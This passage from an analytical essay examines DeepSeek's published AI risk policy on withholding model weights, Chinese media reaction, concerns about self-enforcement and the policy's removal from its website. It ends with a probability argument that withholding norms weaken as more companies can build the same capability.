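The policy is some evidence that norms of restraint can spread. Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August, and *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. American companies' influence doesn't fully explain this, though. DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and these companies may also want to satisfy regulators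 or customers.

Chinese reaction focused on whether DeepSeek was about to abandon open weights, as many developers feared. In the policy, DeepSeek says it will continue to publish weights and doesn't regard openness as a risk in itself, and 观察者网 reads the policy as drawing a safety boundary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, raises the more practical concern that a company may not enforce its own promises when they conflict with its commercial interests. The committee that must approve L2 releases consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and the company records the L3 safety margin internally.

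It is also unclear whether the policy is settled. On 4 December, a day after the document was published, 观察者网 found that it was no longer on DeepSeek's website, although users had saved copies. The removal may have an innocent explanation, such as a correction.

Even a sincerely held norm of withholding works only if every company that could publish the same thing follows it. If five companies can build a model and each has an independent 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that none of them publishes is 59%. With 50 companies, it is about 0.5%. Restraint is therefore more likely to work for frontier hacking abilities, which few companies can afford to develop, than for voice cloning, which Kyutai fitted into a model of 100 million parameters.
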